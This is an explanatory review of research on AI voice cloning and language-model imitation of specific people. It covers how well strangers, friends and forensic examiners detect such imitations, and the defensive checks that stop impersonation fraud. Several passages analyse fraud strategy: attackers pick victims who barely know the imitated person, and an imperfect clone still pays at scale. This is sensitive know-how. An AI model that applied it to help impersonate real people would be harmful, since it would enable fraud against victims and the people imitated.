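# How attackers choose victims who barely know the person being impersonated, and why imperfect imitations still work at scale

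## What partial fidelity means and who has to be fooled

Impersonation is pretending to be another, real person in order to obtain money, information, access or influence. Until recently a human had to do the imitating, but software now does much of it. Voice-cloning systems can produce new sentences in a person's voice from a short recording, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in a person's manner from samples of their messages. The copies are often imperfect, and how much the flaws matter depends on who hears or reads them. Suppose a caller plays the cloned voice of a woman named Ruth to two people. A clerk at her pension provider, who has never spoken to Ruth, hears a woman of about the right age with about the right accent and opens her file. Ruth's sister hears the same clip and wonders why Ruth sounds so flat and why she said "regarding",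 a word Ruth never uses.

The *imitated person* is the real person the attacker pretends to be, here Ruth. The *victim* is the person the attacker tries to deceive, here the clerk or the sister. Ruth may well be harmed too, but the attacker isn't trying to deceive her. Research papers often call the imitated person the "target", which can be confusing because in everyday speech the target of a fraud is the person who loses the money.

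### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether an imitation seems human, whether it seems to be the person being impersonated, and whether the victim acts on it are three separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the other two.

Most experiments on synthetic speech test only whether listeners can tell a machine from a human being, not whether they would mistake the voice for a particular person's. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Choong, 2026) reports that listeners catch fake recordings about as often as they did in 2021, a little over 70% of the time, but that their accuracy on genuine recordings has dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) finds that clones sound realistic but no more human than actual humans.

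Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked listeners whether two clips had the same speaker and whether a recording was AI-generated. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, listeners judged a clone and its human original to be the same speaker on about 80% of trials, but recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The listeners had two clips to compare, while a victim on the telephone can compare the caller's voice only with his memory of the real one, if he has any. The difference between the two questions is easier to see in writing, where a text message can seem human-written and still sound nothing like one's brother.

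Whether the victim acts is a separate question. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) argues that defences aimed at spotting synthetic media overlook the victim's decision, which is the point at which fraud succeeds, and that an imitation need only be plausible to someone who is under emotional pressure and short of time. Ashraf does not test this argument, but the distinction between detecting an imitation and deciding to act is sound. The clerk may find the caller odd but process the request anyway because every detail on the form is correct. A son who is convinced he is hearing his mother may send no money because he has none. The victim may also make an *independent check*, a test that does not rely on resemblance, such as calling back on a known number or asking for a shared secret. Such a check can stop the fraud even when the voice is flawless.

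Researchers therefore have to measure directly whether people act. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, surveyed participants on how much they trusted their chat partner and separately counted how many agreed to try an app the partner suggested. Studies of voices rarely do this. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most listening tests use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context, so researchers know little about how people judge a voice during a scam call.

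### Fidelity, familiarity and the passing threshold

*Fidelity* is how closely an imitation matches the imitated person in voice, style, knowledge and conduct, each of which can vary independently. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* separates deepfakes, which copy a person's appearance, from models that copy a person's behaviour, and expects that someone could combine the two. For written conversation, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, distinguish style from personal knowledge. They count the limits of a person's knowledge as part of it, so an imitation fails if it shows expertise the real person lacks, just as it fails if it gets her university wrong. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, asked friends how they recognised one another in an anonymous chat. The friends mentioned word choice, typos and punctuation, traits such as humour or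 empathy, and biographical facts.

Partial fidelity can mean a copy that is mediocre throughout, or one that reproduces some traits very well and lacks others entirely. For example, a stranger using a clone of Ruth's voice sounds like her but has none of her memories, while a thief who has read her mailbox knows about her past but may get her tone wrong.

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the same speaker sounds different when tired, ill, under stress or talking to a different listener. Someone who knows Ruth well has learned the range of her voice and may notice a sound that falls outside it. But they are also used to her voice varying, so they may attribute a small mismatch in an imitation to a cold or a bad line.

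*Familiarity* is how much first-hand experience the victim has of the imitated person in the channel used. Lavan and McGettigan (2023), in *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, explain that a listener needs a stored representation of a voice to recognise it. On one account they review, the listener works out how the incoming voice differs from an average of all the voices he has heard, then compares those differences with the patterns he has stored for people he knows. He recognises the speaker if one of the patterns is close enough. A stranger has no stored pattern for Ruth, so he cannot detect a mismatch. He still forms an impression of sex, age, accent and character very quickly, and an attacker who imitates Ruth to him only has to get that general impression right.

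Familiarity comes in degrees. Lavan and McGettigan note that listeners recognise their romantic partners' voices very accurately even in difficult conditions, but do much worse with voices learned in a laboratory. *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that longer and more varied exposure builds a sturdier representation of a voice. Even so, *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* notes that people sometimes fail to identify speakers they know.

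The words "in the channel used" are there because people can be close without being familiar with how each other communicates in a given channel. A man may recognize his sister's laugh but not know how she punctuates her texts. Shi and colleagues recorded how close each participant was to the imitated person and how often the two texted. Friends and siblings who seldom texted each other had trouble telling who was writing.

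The *passing threshold* is the lowest fidelity at which enough of a given audience accepts the imitation for the attacker's purpose. Let p(f, k) be the share of victims with familiarity k who accept an imitation of fidelity f, and let q be the share the attacker needs. The threshold is the lowest f at which p(f, k) reaches q. (A single number for f is a simplification, because fidelity has several parts.) Ordinarily p rises with fidelity and falls with familiarity, so the threshold is higher for audiences who know the person better. It is also higher when q is higher. An attacker who leaves a message with 10,000 people and needs 50 of them to believe it has q = 0.5%, while an attacker with one chance to persuade one finance director needs q close to 100%. The claim that "the clone passes" is therefore incomplete unless the audience and purpose are specified.

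### Four audiences

Strangers have never dealt with the imitated person, but they may have a name, job title, photograph or customer file to compare the imitation with. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual Turing Test* that strangers who had only a man's basic profile judged some machine-written replies more plausible than his own.

Acquaintances have met the person or exchanged messages often enough to form a few expectations. In Guo and colleagues' test, people who knew the man ranked his real replies first more often than any imitation. Voices may be harder to judge. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people who knew a professor's voice correctly recognised a clone of it in only 37% of cases. The boundary between acquaintances and friends is unclear. Guo and colleagues call their judges acquaintances,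 although each had been the man's friend for at least three years.

A *close associate* is someone with long first-hand knowledge of the imitated person, such as a relative, friend, assistant or daily colleague. Close associates share memories with the person and know what he would never ask for. They can expose an impostor by accident, for example by mentioning last Sunday's lunch. They may do much worse when they cannot draw on shared history. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of friends play a game that barred personal questions unrelated to a set topic. The players distinguished a friend from another friend's imitation in only 17 of 30 rounds, a result that chance could explain.

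Forensic examiners are the hardest to fool and usually the last to see the imitation. They may never have met the imitated person, but they have methods for comparing the questioned material with a sample of that person's genuine speech or writing. Many of them express the result as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed features if both samples come from the same person, divided by their probability if the questioned sample comes from somebody else in the relevant population. A habit that appears in both samples is therefore much stronger evidence of a match if it is rare than if half the population has it.

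People close to the person being impersonated can miss differences that a forensic examiner notices. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie in 2012 while they were travelling the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she was fond of semicolons and put them into his emails, but forensic linguists on the case saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did. The recipients had known Debbie far longer than any linguist had, but they had no particular reason to study the punctuation in their email.

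Language models do not yet fool this last audience easily, at least with simple methods. Zeng and Nini told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imitate the people who wrote particular emails, text messages and tweets, and its output did not get past established software for verifying authorship. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tried six newer models on product reviews and found that most of the results were still clearly different from the real author's writing. The model that came closest did so partly by copying the author's sentences. They also cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks fooled verification systems in up to 78% of attempts, so a forensic test cannot guarantee who wrote a text. For voices, Yang and colleagues point out that a close match to known recordings no longer shows that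 the person spoke, because a cloning system may have reproduced the matching features.

### The attacker's two choices

An attacker chooses both whom to deceive and whom to imitate. The passing threshold depends on how well the target knows the person being imitated, so he can lower it by changing either choice, without improving the imitation. An attacker who wants to imitate Ruth can approach her pension provider instead of her sister. If he wants to deceive the sister, he can pose as a real employee of her bank whom she has never spoken to.

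Public figures make the second kind of choice easy. Millions of people know who a celebrity or a government minister is, but few know first-hand how that person talks off stage or writes a private message. People may also remember public voices less well than one would expect. In *The Temporal Lobes Differentiate between the Voices of Famous and Unknown People*, a brain-imaging study, listeners recognised or correctly named very few of the famous voices they heard. Some public voices are familiar to nearly everyone in a country, but a voter who could pick out the president's voice in a speech has never had a telephone call from him and does not know how he would begin one.

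An attacker who chooses a victim who barely knows Ruth often gives up the affection or loyalty that would have made her worth imitating, since people do things for a sister that they would not do for a stranger. He needs another reason for the victim to comply, such as the authority of an office, the fame of a name, or a routine that obliges a clerk to help whoever gives the right details.

### What the two sides disagree about

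Some argue that an imitation is of limited use if it can't fool people who know the impersonated person well. The people who can release large sums or hand over confidential files on someone's word often work with that person every day. They know the person's voice and habits, and they can ask a question that no outsider could answer. On this view, the experiments in which friends detect the imitation show a real barrier, and an attacker who avoids friends is left with less valuable victims.

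The other side replies that the limit matters little, because attackers choose their victims and don't have to call the sister. If enough people barely know the imitated person, and a few of them will do something useful for the attacker, then the attacker loses little beyond the effort of trying when everyone else refuses. Economists of fraud have made this point formally. Both sides can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about how many worthwhile victims lie outside the circle of close associates, how hard they are to find, and how often the attacker must fool someone who knows the imitated person well to get what they want.

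Who has to be fooled also affects whether convincing impersonation of specific people arrives before general AI, meaning systems that match humans across most intellectual work. To withstand a sister's questions for weeks, an imitator needs memory, judgement and up-to-date knowledge of the impersonated person's life, and those may come only with fairly general abilities. Much narrower tools might be enough to fool people who barely know that person. Shi and colleagues got their best results from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small even by 2025 standards.

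## Written imitations judged by strangers, acquaintances and friends

Someone imitating a person in writing has to match their word choice, phrasing and knowledge of their own life, but not their face or voice. Language models can now pass as human without much difficulty. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a real person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. When the model was instructed to play a carefully written character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. They did not have to recognise a particular person, but four other experiments asked people to tell a specific individual from an imitation. In three of those four, at least some of the judges knew the individual personally.

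### Readers of Daniel Dennett

The earliest of the four studies predates ChatGPT. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) worked with the cooperation of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will, to imitate him. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower body of text, so that its output becomes more like that text. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for quality.

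Judges saw five answers at a time and guessed which one was Dennett's, so random guessing would score 20%. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, far below the 80% the researchers had predicted. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, which was not significantly different from the experts' score. Only 18% of the blog readers had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett, compared with 68% of the experts. The 98 ordinary participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, scored 24%, which was not reliably better than chance.

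With five options, judges will get some answers right by luck. If a judge either recognises Dennett's answer or picks at random, the experts' score of 51% means they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 plus a fifth of the remaining 0.61). The same calculation gives 35% for the blog readers and 5% for the ordinary participants.

The groups answered different questions, so the drop from 48% to 24% doesn't measure the value of knowing Dennett's work. The experts and blog readers knew they were looking for Dennett. The researchers told the ordinary participants only that one answer came from a well-known philosopher, and asked them to pick the one by "the actual human philosopher". Most couldn't have recognised his writing, since 83% had never heard of him. Their score shows that the machine's answers sounded about as much like a human philosopher as Dennett's did, but not how a stranger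 would do with a page of Dennett's prose to compare.

The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. The experts did worst on the question of whether a robot could have beliefs. Dennett quipped that the best way to make such a robot is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose that answer, and eleven chose one of the model's. Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with his early work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence to the answer. Readers who know somebody's views well expect consistency, so they can miss the real person's answer when it seems inconsistent.

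Participants in this study could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that it was not a Turing test, and they assume that experts would have reliably exposed the model in conversation. The test also used paragraphs of philosophy, and someone who has read all of Dennett's books may have no idea how he would word an email asking for a favour.

### Three-minute chats with someone you know

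Shi and colleagues tested imitations in conversation, with 114 participants who were each at least acquainted with one or more of the 12 people imitated. In each three-minute chat, a participant discussed a set topic with either the person they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged whether the partner was human or AI. Participants knew the purpose of the study and learned the right answer after every chat.

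The best system was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, which the researchers trained on the imitated person's message history. They also gave it a memory that condensed old conversations into summaries, grouped them under broader themes, and fetched the ones that seemed relevant to the chat. This system passed as human in 44.44% of 108 chats. Larger models received a sample of the person's messages and the same kind of memory, but no extra training. Of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25% of chats, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5% and GPT-4o in about 5%. The small model matched Claude after fine-tuning on just 500 examples.

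Judges who were on the lookout for machines accepted the real friend or relative in only 70.53% of 285 chats. The 44% should therefore be compared with 71%, not 100%, which means the judges accepted the best imitation about 63% as often as the real person. Sampling error alone gives the 44% a range of about 35% to 54%.

The question "human or AI?" combines two judgements that a victim would make separately, whether the partner is human and whether it is the person they know. The only human a participant could expect was the person they knew, so voting "human" meant accepting the identity. But a participant could vote "AI" because the partner was too polished or too cheerful, without considering whether it sounded like their friend. A partner who seemed human and said nothing distinctive could also pass without resembling anyone in particular.

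Of the traits the researchers recorded, only experience with AI and how often the participant texted the imitated person significantly predicted who would guess right; closeness did not. This is the best evidence that familiarity helps only if it comes from the channel being imitated, but it is weaker than it looks. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and close friends tend to text more, which makes the effects of closeness and texting hard to separate. Frequent texters also know more about what their friends have been doing, so their advantage may come from that knowledge as much as from recognizing their friends' style. Which model a participant faced also mattered more than anything about the participant.

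### What a stranger can judge

Guo and colleagues compared strangers with acquaintances more directly than anyone else has. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, to build five imitations of a volunteer from about ten years of his private messages (72,652 in all). One imitation was fine-tuned on the messages, two looked up relevant old material before replying, and two did both. The volunteer also answered 60 prompts, half small talk and half questions about his opinions. Judges then ranked his reply and the five imitations by how plausibly each came from him.

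The seven acquaintances, none of them an immediate relative, preferred his real replies to the best imitation by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.006). The five strangers, who had a profile of his work experience, education and demographic details, significantly preferred one of the imitations to his real replies (p ≈ 0.00000005).

That figure is less conclusive than it looks because it was calculated as if each ranking were separate evidence, when the same five people made all of them, about one man. It shows only that these five strangers consistently preferred this imitation. Five other judges, or a different volunteer, could have produced another result.

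The strangers had never read a message from the man, so they could not have been judging resemblance. They could judge whether a reply suited someone of his age, education and job, and whether it sensibly answered the question. When asked whether he was drawn more to big cities or to the slower pace of small ones, he replied bluntly that he preferred big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. An imitation that had memory but no training on his style leaned towards the city, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. On average, the acquaintances ranked this the least plausible of the five imitations, but a stranger would have no reason to mark it down for being balanced.

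Acquaintances generally ranked the two imitations without style training below the other three, but the strangers' favourite was one of those two. Strangers were applying a different standard from acquaintances, not just a more lenient one. They judge an imitation by how well it matches the kind of person the profile describes, and a real person who is curt or eccentric may match that less well than a machine does. A more faithful imitation is normally more likely to be accepted, but among people who know nothing about the individual it may be no more likely at all.

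Strangers judge imitations better when they have a sample of the person's writing to compare. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) reports a small test in which 15 postgraduates read a Twitter conversation and chose which of two replies sounded more like one of the people in it. Seven chose the real reply, five chose a language model's and three accepted both. The researchers then had the model work from a paraphrase that left out the conversation's informal style. This time 14 of the 15 chose the real reply, and nobody chose the model's alone. A clerk can make a similar comparison if he checks the customer's earlier emails on file.

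### Friends who could not ask personal questions

Wellyanto and colleagues asked friends of the lead author to identify him in a chat without knowing that a machine was involved, which made the task harder than spotting a machine. The system that imitated him ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and drew on 434,085 messages that he had sent or received, a short autobiography, a personality test and notes on his writing habits. The judges were 20 male friends who had known him for two to 13 years. Each chatted for up to ten minutes with two anonymous partners about an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stranded on a skyscraper, and then said which partner was the author.

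In one round the system took the author's place, and a human friend tried to impersonate him. The judges picked the system in 7 of 10 games. In a later round the author played against the system, and the judges correctly picked him in 13 of 20.

Neither result is reliably different from guessing. The judges would have needed at least 15 correct choices out of 20, or 9 out of 10, to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for 13 correct out of 20 runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been only guessing or may usually be able to tell. If the true rate were 65%, a study would need roughly 85 rounds to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing. The results therefore don't establish whether friends can recognize the system's imitations.

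Other features of the set-up could have pushed the score in either direction. The author was answering two chats at once when he played against the system. All the judges had already read the system's messages in the earlier round, and half of them had spent that round impersonating him.

The ban on personal questions matters more for fraud, because a suspicious friend would ask exactly that kind of question. Asking about last year's birthday present would have exposed the impostor at once. Under the same rule, friends could not reliably beat chance even against human impostors, so a machine had little room to do visibly worse.

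In another respect, the game was harder for the impostor than real life is. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that their judges were looking for a deceiver, whereas people in ordinary conversation assume that the other person is who he claims to be. Tech Times UK's *Wife Tests AI Replies on Her Husband* (2026) describes how Polly Hudson, a writer for the Guardian, texted her husband replies suggested by her iPhone's AI without his noticing. This is only one couple, and he had no reason to doubt messages from his wife's own phone. A real victim is likely to be less suspicious at first than the friends in the game, but much freer to investigate once something seems wrong.

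Researchers have hardly measured how much that freedom matters for imitations of specific people, but ordinary Turing tests provide some evidence. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a review of research on AI copies of personalities, notes that judges who could not question their partners performed below chance, and concludes that judges' ability to tell humans from machines comes from active questioning.

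### What gave the imitations away

The system often exaggerated habits the author had, or nearly had, by using them too often or at the wrong moment. The author's friends complained of too many emojis, a laughing face and a sweating face repeatedly paired, and three messages that began with "Yo bruh" and had the same format. One friend noticed that the system said "let's gooooo" too early in a conversation, since the author usually saves it for the end.

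The imitation of Dennett showed a milder form of the same thing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched the model's answers for five-word phrases that also occurred in its training texts. They found 124 different ones in 3,240 words, or about 38 per thousand, compared with 18 in the 745 words of Dennett's own answers, or about 24 per thousand. They suggest that the model was in some respects a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite phrases than he was.

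To notice that an imitation exaggerates a habit, a reader needs to know roughly how often the person normally does it. An overdone catchphrase that alerts a friend may therefore strike a stranger as a sign of personality. Even friends can find exaggeration persuasive. Seven judges picked the system over the author, and five of them said they had relied on writing style.

Friends could use shared history to spot imitations, even when the relevant facts were in the data. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system was given the same conversation but did not pick up on the reference. In another chat, it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and that friend wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

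Giving a model more memories does not fully solve this. In Shi and colleagues' study, participants rated partners from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Adding the memory system raised the fine-tuned model's average rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17, but its average on general topics fell from 3.48 to 3.19. The researchers saw the model force remembered details into conversations where they did not belong.

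Present circumstances were even harder to fake. Participants who asked about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, consistently identified the machine, and asking where the partner was at that moment also worked. Asking directly whether the partner was an AI did not work, because the models stayed in character. Chatbots that can search the web can now look up such events, but they still can't find out what the imitated person had for breakfast unless some record of it exists.

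Questions like these help only a victim who can check the answers. If a friend knows that Ruth is in Leeds this week, a message saying she is at home in Bristol will sound wrong, but a clerk at her pension provider would accept either location. Two people who know each other can also agree on a secret question in advance, so the check doesn't depend on what one of them happens to know about the other.

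Some friends noticed the imitation's behavior more than its wording. One called the supposed author incompetent and got no reaction, although the real man "would've pushed back". Another found the system less proactive than his friend. The researchers may have partly caused this by telling the model to stay on topic. But predicting how someone will react is difficult even with plenty of data. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work by Peng and colleagues, who built models of individuals from more than 500 survey answers each. The models' responses correlated only weakly with the real people's, at about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement.

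People also write differently to different readers. An early version of the author's system that drew only on WhatsApp, which he used with his family, was polite and reserved, while a version that drew only on his messages from the dating app Tinder flirted aggressively. An impostor who has obtained one set of a person's messages may therefore imitate her well, but in the style she uses with someone else. A recipient who has never had a message from her is the least likely to notice the difference.

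### How steep the gradient is

In text, judges seem to improve most when they have some experience of the person's writing instead of none. In Guo and colleagues' study, strangers preferred a machine to the real man, but his friends did not. Nobody has shown that knowing the person better than that makes much difference. Experts on Dennett's work barely outscored the blog readers, and closeness did not predict success in Shi and colleagues' chats. Friends who can't ask questions are fallible judges. They accepted the best imitation in 44% of the three-minute chats and chose the system over the real author in 7 of 20 games.

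The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The scores can't be compared directly because the judges chose among different numbers of options and answered different questions. After the same correction for guessing as before, the Dennett experts recognised the real answer 39% of the time and the author's friends recognised him 30% of the time, but the interval around the second figure runs from zero to more than 60%. Only Guo and colleagues changed the audience while keeping the task nearly the same, and they had twelve judges and one imitated man. None of the four experiments let close relatives ask whatever they liked for as long as they liked, which is where familiarity should help most.

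A 44% pass rate is more than enough for an attacker who needs ten replies from a hundred friends, but it is risky for one who has to persuade a particular friend, especially since that friend may warn the person being imitated.

Better imitations may reduce the advantage of judges who know the person well. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to produce short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, readers with a graduate degree in creative writing judged the human imitators closer to the author's style by about six to one, while general readers had no preference. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. After that, the trained readers judged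 the AI version closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. The trained readers were experts in prose but did not necessarily have a long familiarity with a given author, and they compared the AI with human imitators, never with the author.

Friends can also fail to spot an imitation. In Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, the novelist Vauhini Vara recounts competing with a model that Chakrabarty had trained on her work. Karan Mahajan, a novelist and her friend for decades, could not tell her writing from the model's. Vara admits that she chose some of her own passages because she thought they could pass for AI, which made the task harder for him.

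All four experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to a test of newer models, Gupta and Ishihara's study of product reviews, used software instead of human judges. The software compared the output of six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, with the writing of 100 reviewers. Most of the output missed the reviewers' style and carried the marks of the model that produced it. Reviewers who wrote very consistently were easier to imitate, but an unusual style didn't reliably protect against imitation. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) likewise found that models working from a few samples struggle to pick up the unstated habits of everyday writers.

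These results suggest that a model can become far more capable in general without becoming a much better mimic, at least when the user gives it only instructions and samples. Models' access to personal data may change faster than their mimicry. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. A system with that access has the shared history and much of the recent news that earlier imitations gave themselves away by lacking.

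## Cloned voices, familiar listeners and divided attention

The victim of a telephone fraud usually hears the voice once, in real time, and can't go back over it like a written message. But people have a lifetime's practice at recognising voices, so one might expect someone who knows the imitated person well to notice a clone at once. Researchers have tested strangers to the speaker much more thoroughly than friends or relatives, and the listeners in nearly all these tests were already looking for fakes.

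### How clones sound to strangers

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports that listeners accepted clones as the same speaker 80% of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only the first two of each speaker's 32 recordings. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people. The median listener answered "same speaker" for every pair of genuine clips from one person, for 83% of pairs with one clip from a real person and one from their clone, and for 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. The clones therefore sounded much more like the real person than someone with a similar voice did.

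Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips made these listeners more accurate, but in the other experiment longer clips made people more willing to say that two voices belonged to the same speaker. A long recording may make a clone easier to recognise as artificial but also more convincing as the person it imitates.

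Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements from the 1,768 players of their online listening game. Players caught 71% of the fakes on average. They caught 75% to 77% of those made with some older or simpler methods, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which anyone can use.

The researchers interpret the drop in accuracy on genuine speech since 2021 as growing distrust, and say that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Their own figures suggest that both things happened. If players had merely become readier to answer "fake", they should have caught more fakes than in 2021, and they caught slightly fewer. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from his readiness to give one of the answers. It measures the ability as

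d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine clips called fake),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who can't tell the difference at all has a d′ of zero. The published averages give a d′ of about 1.21 for 2021 and 0.92 for 2026.

This is only a rough comparison. The game shows players the most deceptive fakes more often, and some of the genuine recordings come from collections that did not exist in 2021. The players were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in deepfakes.

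This kind of distrust gives a potential victim little protection. The players called 36% of genuine recordings fake, and someone who doubted that many real callers would soon have to stop acting on those doubts.

### Whether knowing the voice helps

Familiarity helps listeners identify speakers in natural speech, even when the speakers are not partners or friends. In *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) asked people to sort clips from the television comedy *Derry Girls* by speaker. Those who knew the programme sorted them more accurately than those who did not, and knowing the characters' voices helped more than knowing the Northern Irish accent.

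Recognising a genuine voice and rejecting a good copy are different tasks, however, and the few experiments with clones disagree about whether familiarity helps.

The most discouraging figure is a 37% recognition rate from *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, for which Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned a German professor's voice from about three hours of recordings. The rate is an average over all 102 listeners, about a third of whom did not know his voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* incorrectly attributes it to people who knew the professor.

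The percentages that Barnekow and colleagues report for each group match the share of clips on which the group's majority verdict was correct, so they don't seem to be the share of individual answers that were right. Hesitant answers ("rather real", "rather fake") had half weight, and "no idea" answers did not count.

| Listeners | Number | Fakes the group got right (of 11) | Genuine clips the group got right (of 10) |
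|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the professor only from online lectures | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Colleagues and other faculty members | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Mixed group, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 3 | 4 |

Students who had met the professor spotted one more fake than students who had not. His colleagues, some of whom had presumably known him for years, were no better at spotting fakes than a group made up mostly of strangers. Barnekow and colleagues suggest that the students were more motivated, had younger ears and knew more about the technology, and that some listeners replayed clips against instructions.

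The way the clips were prepared could also have misled listeners. The researchers added noise, reverberation and other effects to the professional recordings so that their quality would not give them away, and some listeners said they had judged by such features. The cloning system, Tacotron 2, dates from 2018, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the same listeners would do against current clones.

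López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) used newer clones from ElevenLabs in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*. They played 28 Spanish speakers interview clips of ten Spanish celebrities, half genuine and half cloned, and asked after each clip whether the listener knew the celebrity's voice. Listeners correctly identified clips as genuine or cloned 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

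The experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage. It produced at most 560 judgements of these clips, so if listeners knew about half the voices, a true advantage of up to ten percentage points would still fit the result. López-Jareño and colleagues contrast this result with a 2021 survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues, in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones. Cloning has improved since then, which may have removed some of the flaws that gave familiar listeners their advantage.

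Speaking style seemed to matter more. The Spanish listeners scored 74.5% on interviews in their own language but 57.5% on audiobooks, perhaps because the hesitations and unfinished words in interviews are hard to synthesise. Fame is unlikely to explain the gap, even though only the interviews featured celebrities, because scores differed little between known and unknown celebrities.

Familiarity with a speaker might even make cloned speech harder to detect. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, describes preliminary results from 120 listeners in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Listeners correctly identified AI-generated clips 63% of the time when the voice was Donald Trump's, compared with about 73% for Linus Sebastian, a YouTube presenter with a much smaller following. One listener decided that a clip must be genuine because the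 speaker was an "idiot". McVean suggests that strong feelings about a speaker can distract listeners from how the voice sounds.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because one man's voice may be easier to clone than the other's. A better test would play the same clones to people who know the voice and people who don't.

Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other personally. Forty-seven of these adults rated clones and recordings of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 strangers rated the same voices.

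People who knew the speaker generally rated the clones the same as or lower than the recordings on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning systems smooth out accents and ways of speaking, bringing a voice closer to what most listeners like. A friend can tell that something is missing from a voice that a stranger simply finds pleasant. The strangers who preferred a machine's written replies to a real man's may have been responding to a similar smoothing.

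This experiment is the most relevant to an attacker because it involves real friends and a recent cloning system. But it measured impressions, and a listener who finds a voice slightly less trustworthy may still believe it is his friend's. None of these experiments established how often a close associate mistakes a modern clone for the real person.

### Famous voices and voices known in person

An experiment can count both a celebrity's voice and a sister's voice as "familiar", but most people know a celebrity's voice from speeches, interviews or performances. They have heard a sister argue, joke, talk over bad telephone lines and speak when she has just woken up, so they have learned much more about how her voice varies.

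The recordings used to make the clone may matter too. An attacker who clones a celebrity will probably use the kind of public recordings that fans already know, so the clone resembles the voice they remember. A clone of Ruth made from a conference talk would reproduce her public manner, which her sister may seldom hear. A relative could therefore be harder to fool than a fan who has listened for just as many hours, though nobody has tested this directly.

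In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of familiarity. They gave an animated character the cloned voice of either someone the listeners knew or a stranger. Listeners had already rated the known person's personality from memory, and the researchers checked whether the familiar voice brought their ratings of the character closer to their ratings of the person.

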